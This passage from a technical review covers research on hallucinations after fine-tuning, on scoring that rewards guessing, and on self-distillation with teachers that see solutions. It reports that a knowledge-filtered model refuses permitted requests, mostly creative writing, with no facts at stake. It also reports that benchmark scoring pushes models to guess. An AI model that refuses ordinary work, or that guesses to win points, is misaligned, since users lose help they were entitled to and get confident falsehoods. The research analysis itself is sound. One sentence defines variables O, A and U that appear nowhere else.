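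Their main experiments used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model. They trained it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high.

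Two remedies reduced this loss. In the first, Kaplan and colleagues updated only the network's attention layers, which carry information between words. The model learned the format but only about 1% of the new facts, and it still answered 93.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 78.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. This method suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without adding to its knowledge.

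The second remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts too. Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts and used it as a teacher. The training loss was then

L = (log-loss on the training answers) + λ · (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

where λ sets how strongly training holds the model near the teacher. The teacher has no extra information, unlike a teacher that has seen the answer. With this term, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before.

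Accuracy fell less when the training data was more realistic. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers, the model's accuracy on known facts ended about 2.5 points below its starting level and 7.4 points below the highest level any run reached. With self-distillation, it ended about 3 points above its starting level.

### Made-up towns and random codes

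Kaplan and colleagues then compared three explanations for the loss. The model might have copied the behaviour of answering whether or not it knew the answer, as Schulman proposed. It might have run out of capacity to store facts. Or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones.

To separate these, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million invented facts about the places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning facts about the places with codes lowered it by at most 4 points, however many it learned.

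Limited capacity can't easily explain this, because a million codes should take up as much room as a million names. The researchers argue that copied behaviour can't explain it either, because both sets trained the model equally to answer questions about places it didn't know. They also replaced parts of the invented names with random characters, which made the network's internal representations of the places less similar to those of real cities. With 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss rose steadily with similarity.

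| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name made from real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the network as a memory that links an internal representation of each place, called its key, to an answer. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, its score for "Greece" as the location of Milan changes by roughly

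η · (strength of the push towards "Greece") · (key of Bergadena · key of Milan)

Here η is the learning rate, and the last bracket measures the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are similar, the update also moves the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, but if the new place is a random code, the overlap is small and the answer remains Italy. One update rarely changes an answer, but thousands can add up until the wrong country scores higher. The account predicts which facts are most at risk, but not exactly how many a model will lose.

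Self-distillation also fits this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found that the network's representations of real places moved by about 11% during training with name-like places, but by only about 5% with random codes or with self-distillation. Penalising large changes to the network's weights didn't help in the same way, so the benefit doesn't come just from changing the weights less.

The test is less decisive against copied behaviour than it first appears, because random codes are easy to recognise. A model could learn to guess when it sees a code without also guessing about Milan. Kang and colleagues' models did something similar when they reserved one kind of response for unfamiliar questions. The partly random names have the same weakness, because they look more like codes as the similarity falls.

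Even so, interference better explains why the model loses facts it knew. A habit of guessing would mainly affect questions the model has no answer to. It doesn't obviously explain why the model would replace "Italy" with "Greece" for a city it could place before fine-tuning.

### Removing claims the model cannot recall

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tests Schulman's proposal on ordinary training conversations. Its method, called knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, limits the facts in the training answers to those the base model (the model after pretraining but before fine-tuning) already has.

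Becker and colleagues started with 3,468 opening exchanges from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. For each answer, another model listed the factual claims and wrote five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if the base model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the claims passed this test. A rewriting model removed the rest and replaced the answer with a refusal if too little remained. Becker and colleagues call this procedure Recall Rewrite.

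They then asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Biography test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality score | 34.1 | 76.4 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported, leaving out refusals | 36.0% | 56.2% |

The rise in the factuality score overstates the improvement because the score counts a refusal as fully supported. A model that refused all 500 requests would score 100. The other rows, which give a fairer picture, show that the number of supported claims fell by about half, while the number of unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000. The supported share rose partly because the model refused to write about the people it knew least. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had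 made things up.

The new model also withheld answers needlessly. In a test that mixed real concepts with invented ones, it declined more of the questions about invented concepts (66.3%, up from 43.9%), but a smaller share of its refusals were justified (71.4%, down from 79.0%). It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 asked for creative writing, where there was no fact to get wrong.

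Recall Rewrite changes several things at once, including the number of refusals in the training data. A further experiment used the same prompts, the same number of ordinary answers and 302 refusals throughout, and varied only the share of known claims.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals in the biography test | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
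| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This is much like Kang and colleagues' result with scattered "I don't know" answers. When the model knows every fact in the ordinary answers, refusals are the main response it sees to unfamiliar subjects. If half the facts are unknown, it also sees many confident answers about unfamiliar subjects, and it rarely refuses. The answers differed in length because unknown claims were scarcer, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

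Training a model on its own answers takes fewer resources and is meant to keep it to what it knows. A method called FLAME does this for factual questions, but it scored 33.4 on biographies, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. A base model's own answers contain many false claims, and FLAME trains the model to repeat them.

### How far the two studies conflict

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that copied behaviour is not the main cause of hallucinations after fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come from training on answers that go beyond what the model knows. The two groups use "hallucination" to mean different things, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict.

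| | Kaplan and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucination is | A wrong answer where the model used to be right | A claim that contradicts real-world facts |
| Main test | Facts the model reliably knew | Biographies, many of little-known people |
| Effect of replying "I don't know" | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Remedy | Learn new facts while staying close to an earlier copy | Remove unknown facts from training |

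Suppose a model could always place Milan in Italy but could never give a minor footballer's date of birth. If it now places Milan in Greece, it has hallucinated by both definitions. If it makes up a birth date for the footballer, it has hallucinated only by the second, because it could not answer correctly before. Most errors in the biography test are probably like the made-up birth date, and Kaplan and colleagues' main test deliberately excludes them.

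Interference and copied behaviour can therefore both affect a model's answers, on different questions. The studies agree that learning unknown facts in fine-tuning does harm and disagree only about why. Neither tested the other's explanation on the other's questions. Interference may have contributed to the false claims in Becker and colleagues' biographies, but it doesn't readily explain why refusals rose from 4 to 214 when only the share of known claims changed.

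A direct test would be to ask Kaplan and colleagues' self-distilled model about people it has never encountered. If interference causes most made-up biographies, self-distillation should reduce them. If copied behaviour causes them, the model should keep its old facts but still invent biographies, because the training answers would teach it to reply to every question.

### Errors that begin before fine-tuning

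Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on annotators. They asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of their argument concerns pretraining. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true, and prove that a base model's error rate is at least

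2 · (error rate in judging statements) − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

The counts of valid responses and errors include all possible ones. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. The bound is high for birthdays because they follow no pattern, so a model can't judge birthdays it has never encountered, and because each person has 364 possible wrong dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

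Like the office assistant that lacked the calendar, the model is imitating people who knew a fact that it doesn't. The result doesn't mean every language model must make things up, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But that model would imitate its training text poorly.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

The second part of the argument is about why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If developers train and choose models to do well on such tests, they will end up with models that guess.

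OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates this with two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions.

| Result | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini first, though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. With a point subtracted for each wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 and the newer model −4.

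Kalai and colleagues propose putting such a penalty in the instructions of every test. A wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence the model should have before answering. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, so only a model that is more than 90% sure should answer. Stating t openly means that the same model can do well at every level of caution, by answering freely when mistakes are cheap and holding back when they aren't.

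Scoring can't explain the fine-tuning experiments described above, because Gekhman, Kaplan, Becker and their colleagues changed the models' behaviour by changing only the training answers or the imitation loss, without rewarding guessing. Scoring may better explain why the problem persists in finished products, after developers have had the chance to fix it, but the evidence for this is mostly argument. Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers, calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk with the same title (Vempala (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). In a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept that methods such as looking facts up and training on human feedback reduce the errors but don't eliminate them.

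### Teaching a model when to say it does not know

Kang and colleagues came closest to testing the scoring argument experimentally. They trained two models by reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and taking away 3 for a wrong one. The only difference was the reward for declining to answer, which was −3 for the first model and 0 for the second. On a question with four options, a random guess earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than declining for the first model but worse for the second. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed more and the second declined more.

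Schulman proposed combining imitation with reward. Example answers can teach a model how to express doubt, question a premise or admit a mistake, but he argued that they can't teach it when to do so. With rewards, a model scores poorly when it makes things up on questions it tends to get wrong, so it can learn the limits of its knowledge without anyone having to identify them. Goldberg adds that rewards can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model never says it, so some supervised examples have to come first.

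Gekhman and colleagues estimated what their model knew by questioning it, and supervised training on "I don't know" then taught it to decline many questions that it would have got wrong. Goldberg's further claim that supervised learning can't do this at all, because nobody knows what a model knows, therefore looks too strong. But sorting each short question by whether the model knew the answer took 170 answers from the model, and Becker and colleagues describe their own procedure as too resource-intensive for large training sets.

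Training with rewards has its own problems. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, and The Decoder reports that the reward model OpenAI used at the time predicted only which of two answers people would prefer, not how much more accurate the preferred answer was. The people comparing answers may also lack the facts to check them, in which case the reward goes to whatever sounds convincing.

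Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model can also learn to reward false claims. They trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5. Some of these contained true facts that the reward model could not check, so it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. They trained another on text written by its own base model, in which unfamiliar claims were usually false, so it learned to give them low scores. Language models trained with the first reward model wrote biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with 64% for the second and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 54%, 80% and 45%. The second reward model led to far fewer false facts without reducing the number of true ones.

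OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gives some idea of how this works in a full training process, because its developers released a copy after each stage. Becker and colleagues gave these copies their biography test. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused 9 of the 500 requests, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. It refused 200 after preference training and 229 after reinforcement learning, when 51.8% of its claims were supported. The number of supported claims rose slightly, from 4,638 after supervised fine-tuning to 4,860 after reinforcement learning, whereas Recall Rewrite had cut it by about 30% when applied to the same base model. The stages used different data as well as different methods, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the data or the methods taught the model to refuse.

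## Language models taught by copies that have seen the answer

Mathematics problems often come with worked solutions, which a developer can use in training but the model won't have when it answers a new question. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to write those solutions. In 2026, several research groups instead showed each solution to a second copy of the model and used that copy as the teacher, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues did with a user's next message.

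A copy of the model that has seen the solution can serve as a privileged expert. It requires little more than a longer prompt and can label every word the student writes. But the student must later work without the solution, and researchers disagree about whether it learns anything from the solution itself.

### One model with two prompts

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced a method called on-policy self-distillation. It starts with a problem x and a reference solution y*. The student receives only the problem and writes an attempt ŷ. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model, but unlike the copy that Kaplan and colleagues used to protect old facts, it has extra information. It receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It never writes an answer. It reads the student's attempt and gives a probability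 to every possible next token at each position n:

Student: p_S(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₙ₋₁)

Teacher: p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₁ … ŷₙ₋₁)

Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

L = Σₙ D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₁ … ŷₙ₋₁) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₙ₋₁) )

averaged over problems and attempts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which worked better in this direction than the alternatives tested. Here O is the problem and the attempt so far, A is the next token, and U is the solution.

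Suppose the problem is to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student has written "6x" and gives "+" a probability of 0.6 and "−" 0.4. The solution contains "6x + 2", so the teacher gives "+" 0.99. The divergence at this position is 0.99 · log(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.4) ≈ 0.46, and reducing it makes "+" more likely.

Reinforcement learning gives much sparser feedback. In a common form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training favours those with the right final answer. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit or blame. If all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

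Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three sizes of Qwen3, an open model, using up to 30,000 problems. The table shows average scores on three mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
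| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% |

The last two columns use the best scores each model reached during training, which makes both methods look better. After a fixed 100 steps, self-distillation improved the two larger models by only 0.2 and 1.6 points. But it took much less compute, since it used one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

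Zhao and colleagues also capped how much any one token could add to the loss. The teacher and student differed most on connecting words, and without the cap these words outweighed the numbers and symbols.

### Why a teacher with the solution rarely doubts

Suppose a student working alone reaches a kind of step that it gets right 70% of the time, and that stopping to check is always worth the effort. The teacher can compare the step with the solution, so it might give "wait" a probability of 0.01 when the step is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. The student can't tell these cases apart, so it learns the average, 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157, and will check about one such step in six, at random. An expert that can see the tiger fails to demonstrate listening for much the same reason.

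This is partly a gap in computation, which a more capable student could close. But the problem doesn't determine which of several routes the reference solution takes.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how seeing a solution changes a model's writing. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, 100 problems that it solved between an eighth and half of the time. They counted the uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

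| What the model saw besides the problem | Correct | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without the reasoning behind it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Its own rewrite of a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses contain fewer doubt words, but the rate of these words also fell, from about 14 per thousand tokens when the model was given no solution to 5 when it was given a full one.

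Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct responses. When it had written them without seeing a solution, its AIME 2024 score changed little, from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them after seeing a full solution, that score fell to 20.2%, and its score on MATH500, an easier test, fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. Checking the answers wouldn't have revealed the problem, because every response in both sets reached the right one. However, the responses written with a solution were also about a sixth as long as the others, so the loss of doubt wasn't the only difference.

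Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of suppressing doubt more directly in a companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They told models to solve problems without expressing any uncertainty, then fine-tuned each model on 800 of its own correct responses. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score fell from 80.0% to 43.3% (11 fewer problems), and the 7-billion-parameter version's fell from 50.0% to 30.0% (6 fewer). Three other models, which had solved only four or five problems before fine-tuning, each solved two to four fewer afterward.

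The companion paper also shows why doubt is useful even though it is usually mistaken. When reasoning models questioned a step that had no visible error, the attempt had gone wrong only 24.4% of the time. A teacher with the solution can skip the three in four checks that find nothing, but a student can't tell in advance which those are. In another test, the researchers cut off failed attempts by two models that rarely expressed doubt and inserted a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The models then reached the right answer in about 15% of cases. Without the phrase, attempts cut off near the end almost never recovered.

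### Lower scores on unfamiliar problems

These experiments used fixed sets of responses. To test training on the student's own attempts, Kim and colleagues compared GRPO with a form of self-distillation called SDPO, using about 14,000 mathematics problems. GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's AIME 2024 score from 54.7% to 56.0%, while SDPO with full solutions lowered it by about 40% relative to its starting value. The relative drop was 12% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 46% for the 1.7-billion-parameter one. OLMo 3, from a different model family, also ended below its starting score. Removing the reasoning from the teacher's solution reduced the damage.

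One AIME problem that illustrates the difference asks how many ways there are to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, when rows and columns are read as numbers, the two rows add up to 999 and the three columns add up to 99. For the rows to add up to 999, each column's two digits must add up to 9, which allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids. The column condition then requires the top three digits to add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids. The model trained with GRPO used both conditions, checked several examples and answered 45. The self-distilled model stopped after the first condition and answered 1,000.

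Kim and colleagues penalised the ten doubt words during GRPO training to test whether losing doubt was a cause of the lower scores. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than under self-distillation. The effect may have been milder because a model can express doubt in other words. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible raised its doubt words only from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, and the student's scores still fell substantially. Updating the teacher along with the student made the damage worse, because each new teacher was more confident than the last.

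Earlier work had found that SDPO improved accuracy in chemistry while making answers shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the chemistry questions came in only six main types, which appeared in both training and testing. When they trained Qwen3 on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, self-distillation quickly scored well on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On unseen AIME problems, it hurt performance most when the training set was smallest. Short, confident answers seem to suit tasks where the same kinds of problem recur, because the student can learn the solutions well enough that it doesn't need to check its work.

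### Is the solution doing the work?

Kim and colleagues offer a partial explanation for Zhao and colleagues' better results. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Zhao and colleagues' student wrote its attempts with thinking off, while the teacher scored them with thinking on, so the teacher differed from the student in its style of reasoning as well as in having the solution. When Kim and colleagues repeated this setup with the smallest model, scores rose and then declined. When both copies had thinking on, scores declined throughout.

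Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*. They tested all three sizes of Qwen3 with thinking on, which averaged 53.5% before training. Zhao and colleagues' arrangement raised the average to 56.2%. The same arrangement without the solution given to the teacher still raised it to 55.4%, so most of the improvement didn't need the solution. With thinking on for both copies, self-distillation lowered the average to 50.7%.

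They then kept both copies in the same mode and varied what the teacher saw. The table shows the average change in score across five models, in percentage points, for two limits on the length of the student's training attempts.

| What the teacher saw | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| A different problem with its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Only the correct answer | −3.7 | −5.0 |

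The right solution had a small advantage over an unrelated one when attempts were short, but none when they were longer. The correct answer alone did worse than an unrelated solution, even though it contained more information about the problem.

Replacing correct answers with wrong ones made little difference either. The smallest Qwen3 model's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% when its teacher was given correct whole-number answers, and to between 40.8% and 42.2% when its teacher was given wrong ones. A version of OLMo 3 lost between 4.6 and 6.6 points either way.

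The method takes little compute. For the smallest Qwen3 model, 50 steps of self-distillation took 0.66 hours of processor time and 50 steps of GRPO took 114, with similar scores. But the results depended heavily on the starting model. One 4-billion-parameter model reached 34.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and self-distillation then reduced its score to 2.0%.

### Learning from the solution to a different problem

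Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) had already tried unrelated solutions in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, with more striking results. They gave the teacher a different problem with its solution and a statement that this was not a hint. Scores are averages over the three competitions Zhao and colleagues used.

| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
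| None | 36.9% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| Teacher saw the right solution | 40.5% | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| Teacher saw a different problem and its solution | 41.2% | 26.1% | 41.4% |

The two larger models started lower because they ran with thinking turned off, so they had more room to improve than Li and colleagues' models did.

Further tests on the 4-billion-parameter model showed that the content still mattered. A single algebra example, used for every problem, brought the average to 28.5%, and a version with a mistake brought it to 29.6%. Physics problems and solutions lowered it to 15.9%, and a worked solution to 1 + 1 lowered it to 4.3%. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a substantial piece of mathematics changes how the teacher scores the student's words, whether or not it helps with the problem. They trained only one model per condition, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

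In one control, the teacher received only the problem, as the student did, and the average fell to 0.8%. This drop is hard to explain as imitation, because the two copies start out identical and an ordinary imitation loss would have given the student nothing to learn.

### How the cap can reverse the lesson

The cap that Zhao and colleagues placed on each token's contribution may be responsible. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, worked out what it does to training. A token v contributes p_T(v) · log[p_T(v) / p_S(v)] to the divergence, which is positive when the teacher favours the token more than the student does. Once that contribution exceeds the cap, small changes in the student's probability no longer affect it, so the token drops out of training. The student then moves towards a different target,

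r(v) = k(v) · p_T(v) + Q · p_S(v)

where k(v) is 0 for tokens over the cap and 1 for the rest, and Q is the total probability that the teacher gives to tokens over the cap.

Suppose the student gives "wait" a probability of 0.20 and "so" 0.80, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The contribution of "so" is about 0.16. With the cap of 0.05 that Li and colleagues used, "so" no longer affects the update, and the target for "wait" becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.24. Training makes the student write "wait" more often, even though the teacher would write it less often than the student does.

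With thousands of possible tokens the effect is less tidy, but it also appeared in practice. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with thinking turned off for both the student and teacher copies. Without a cap, students moved towards the teacher, wrote less and scored lower. The smallest model's responses shrank from 3,900 tokens to 2,500, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 14.8% to 9.4%. With a cap, students moved away from the teacher. The largest model's responses grew from 5,800 tokens to 13,200, and its score rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

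This helps reconcile the earlier studies. The loss that Kim and colleagues give has no cap, and their students wrote less. Li and colleagues used a cap, and their students wrote about 18% more even as their scores fell, presumably because models with thinking on already reasoned at enough length. He and colleagues also used a cap, but theirs was far lower, at 0.0000001. A higher cap leaves small disagreements in place, so they still pull the student towards the teacher.

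He and colleagues then reversed the training. They moved the student towards a target proportional to p_S(v) · [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]ⁿ, which favours tokens to which the student gives a higher probability than the teacher does. With n = 1, the target for "wait" in the example above is 0.54. Training with this value made responses grow until they hit the 32,000-token limit without finishing, and scores fell to zero. Training with n = 0.1 produced large improvements on AIME 2024. The last column comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested the original models with thinking on.

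| Model size (parameters) | Thinking off | Thinking off, after reversed training | Thinking on, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 14.4% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| 4 billion | 23.1% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| 8 billion | 27.1% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

No model did better after reversed training than it already did with thinking on, though the test settings differed slightly. The training probably restored long reasoning that the models could already do. It also worked nearly as well when the teacher was given solutions to other problems. Both kinds of solution made the teacher less likely to write words such as "maybe" and "wait".

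He and colleagues conclude that privileged teachers control how much a student reasons and don't transfer knowledge. This fits their results but is too strong as a general claim, because all their students came from one family of models. They found that seeing a solution can also make a separate, more capable teacher less effective. When the smallest model trained against such a teacher without a cap, its average on seven tests rose from 35.6% to 53.6% if the teacher saw only the problems, and to 51.2% if the teacher also saw the solutions.

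### Keeping the teacher within the student's reach

A designer can reduce the teacher's advantage by showing it less. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced full solutions with three kinds of hint: the name of a strategy, a way of framing the problem, or just its category. For the grid of digits, the category might be "counting arrangements of digits". The hints averaged between 18 and 39 tokens, compared with 657 for the solutions. LEAD similarly hid information from its driving expert, although here a student may still be able to work out the missing solution by itself.

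Over three training runs at each size, the category hint beat the full solution by about 1.0 point for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one, but made no difference for the smallest model. Tian and colleagues suggest that a small model may need the full procedure because it can't reconstruct the steps from a hint, while a larger one may follow the reference solution too closely. Their teacher had thinking on and their student had it off, and they didn't train a student whose teacher had no hint, so the hints may have helped or may only have done less harm than the solutions.

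Other methods let the teacher see the full solution but filter its probabilities. Ichihara and colleagues explain that Purified OPSD adds a second teacher that sees only the solution, and uses it to suppress the part of the first teacher's advice that is useful only with the solution. According to Li and colleagues, *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses a reward to decide whether to make a token more or less likely, and uses the teacher only to decide by how much. This prevents a confident teacher from discouraging the checks in an attempt that reached the right answer.

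LEAP, the method from *Better than Your Teacher* (2024), trains language models to act in text-based games, shop on websites and use a command line. The teacher corrects the student's steps using information the student lacks, such as where an object is hidden. LEAP keeps the teacher within a set distance δ of an expert without that information, so that the student can imitate the corrections.

If Kullback–Leibler divergence measures both distances from the new expert π, the best compromise has the form

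π(a) ∝ π_informed(a)ʷ · π_uninformed(a)¹⁻ʷ

where w lies between 0 and 1 and falls as δ gets smaller. Suppose a model with the solution would write "wait" 2% of the time at some step, and a careful model without it would do so 30% of the time. With w = 0.5, the constrained teacher writes it about 9% of the time, and with w = 0.25 about 17%. The compromise restores some of the checking but not all of it. It also can't restore an action that the informed expert never takes, such as listening for the tiger.

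*Better than Your Teacher* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed GPT-4o, the stronger model used as a teacher, and that models could also improve by learning from privileged versions of themselves. Its experiments support limiting the teacher in this way, but designers still have to find the right limit by training students with several teachers and testing them without the solutions. Tian and colleagues measured how far each kind of hint moved the teacher from the student before training. Full solutions moved it furthest at every model size but produced the best student only at the smallest. Li and colleagues likewise found that the initial divergence didn't predict whether a model would improve.
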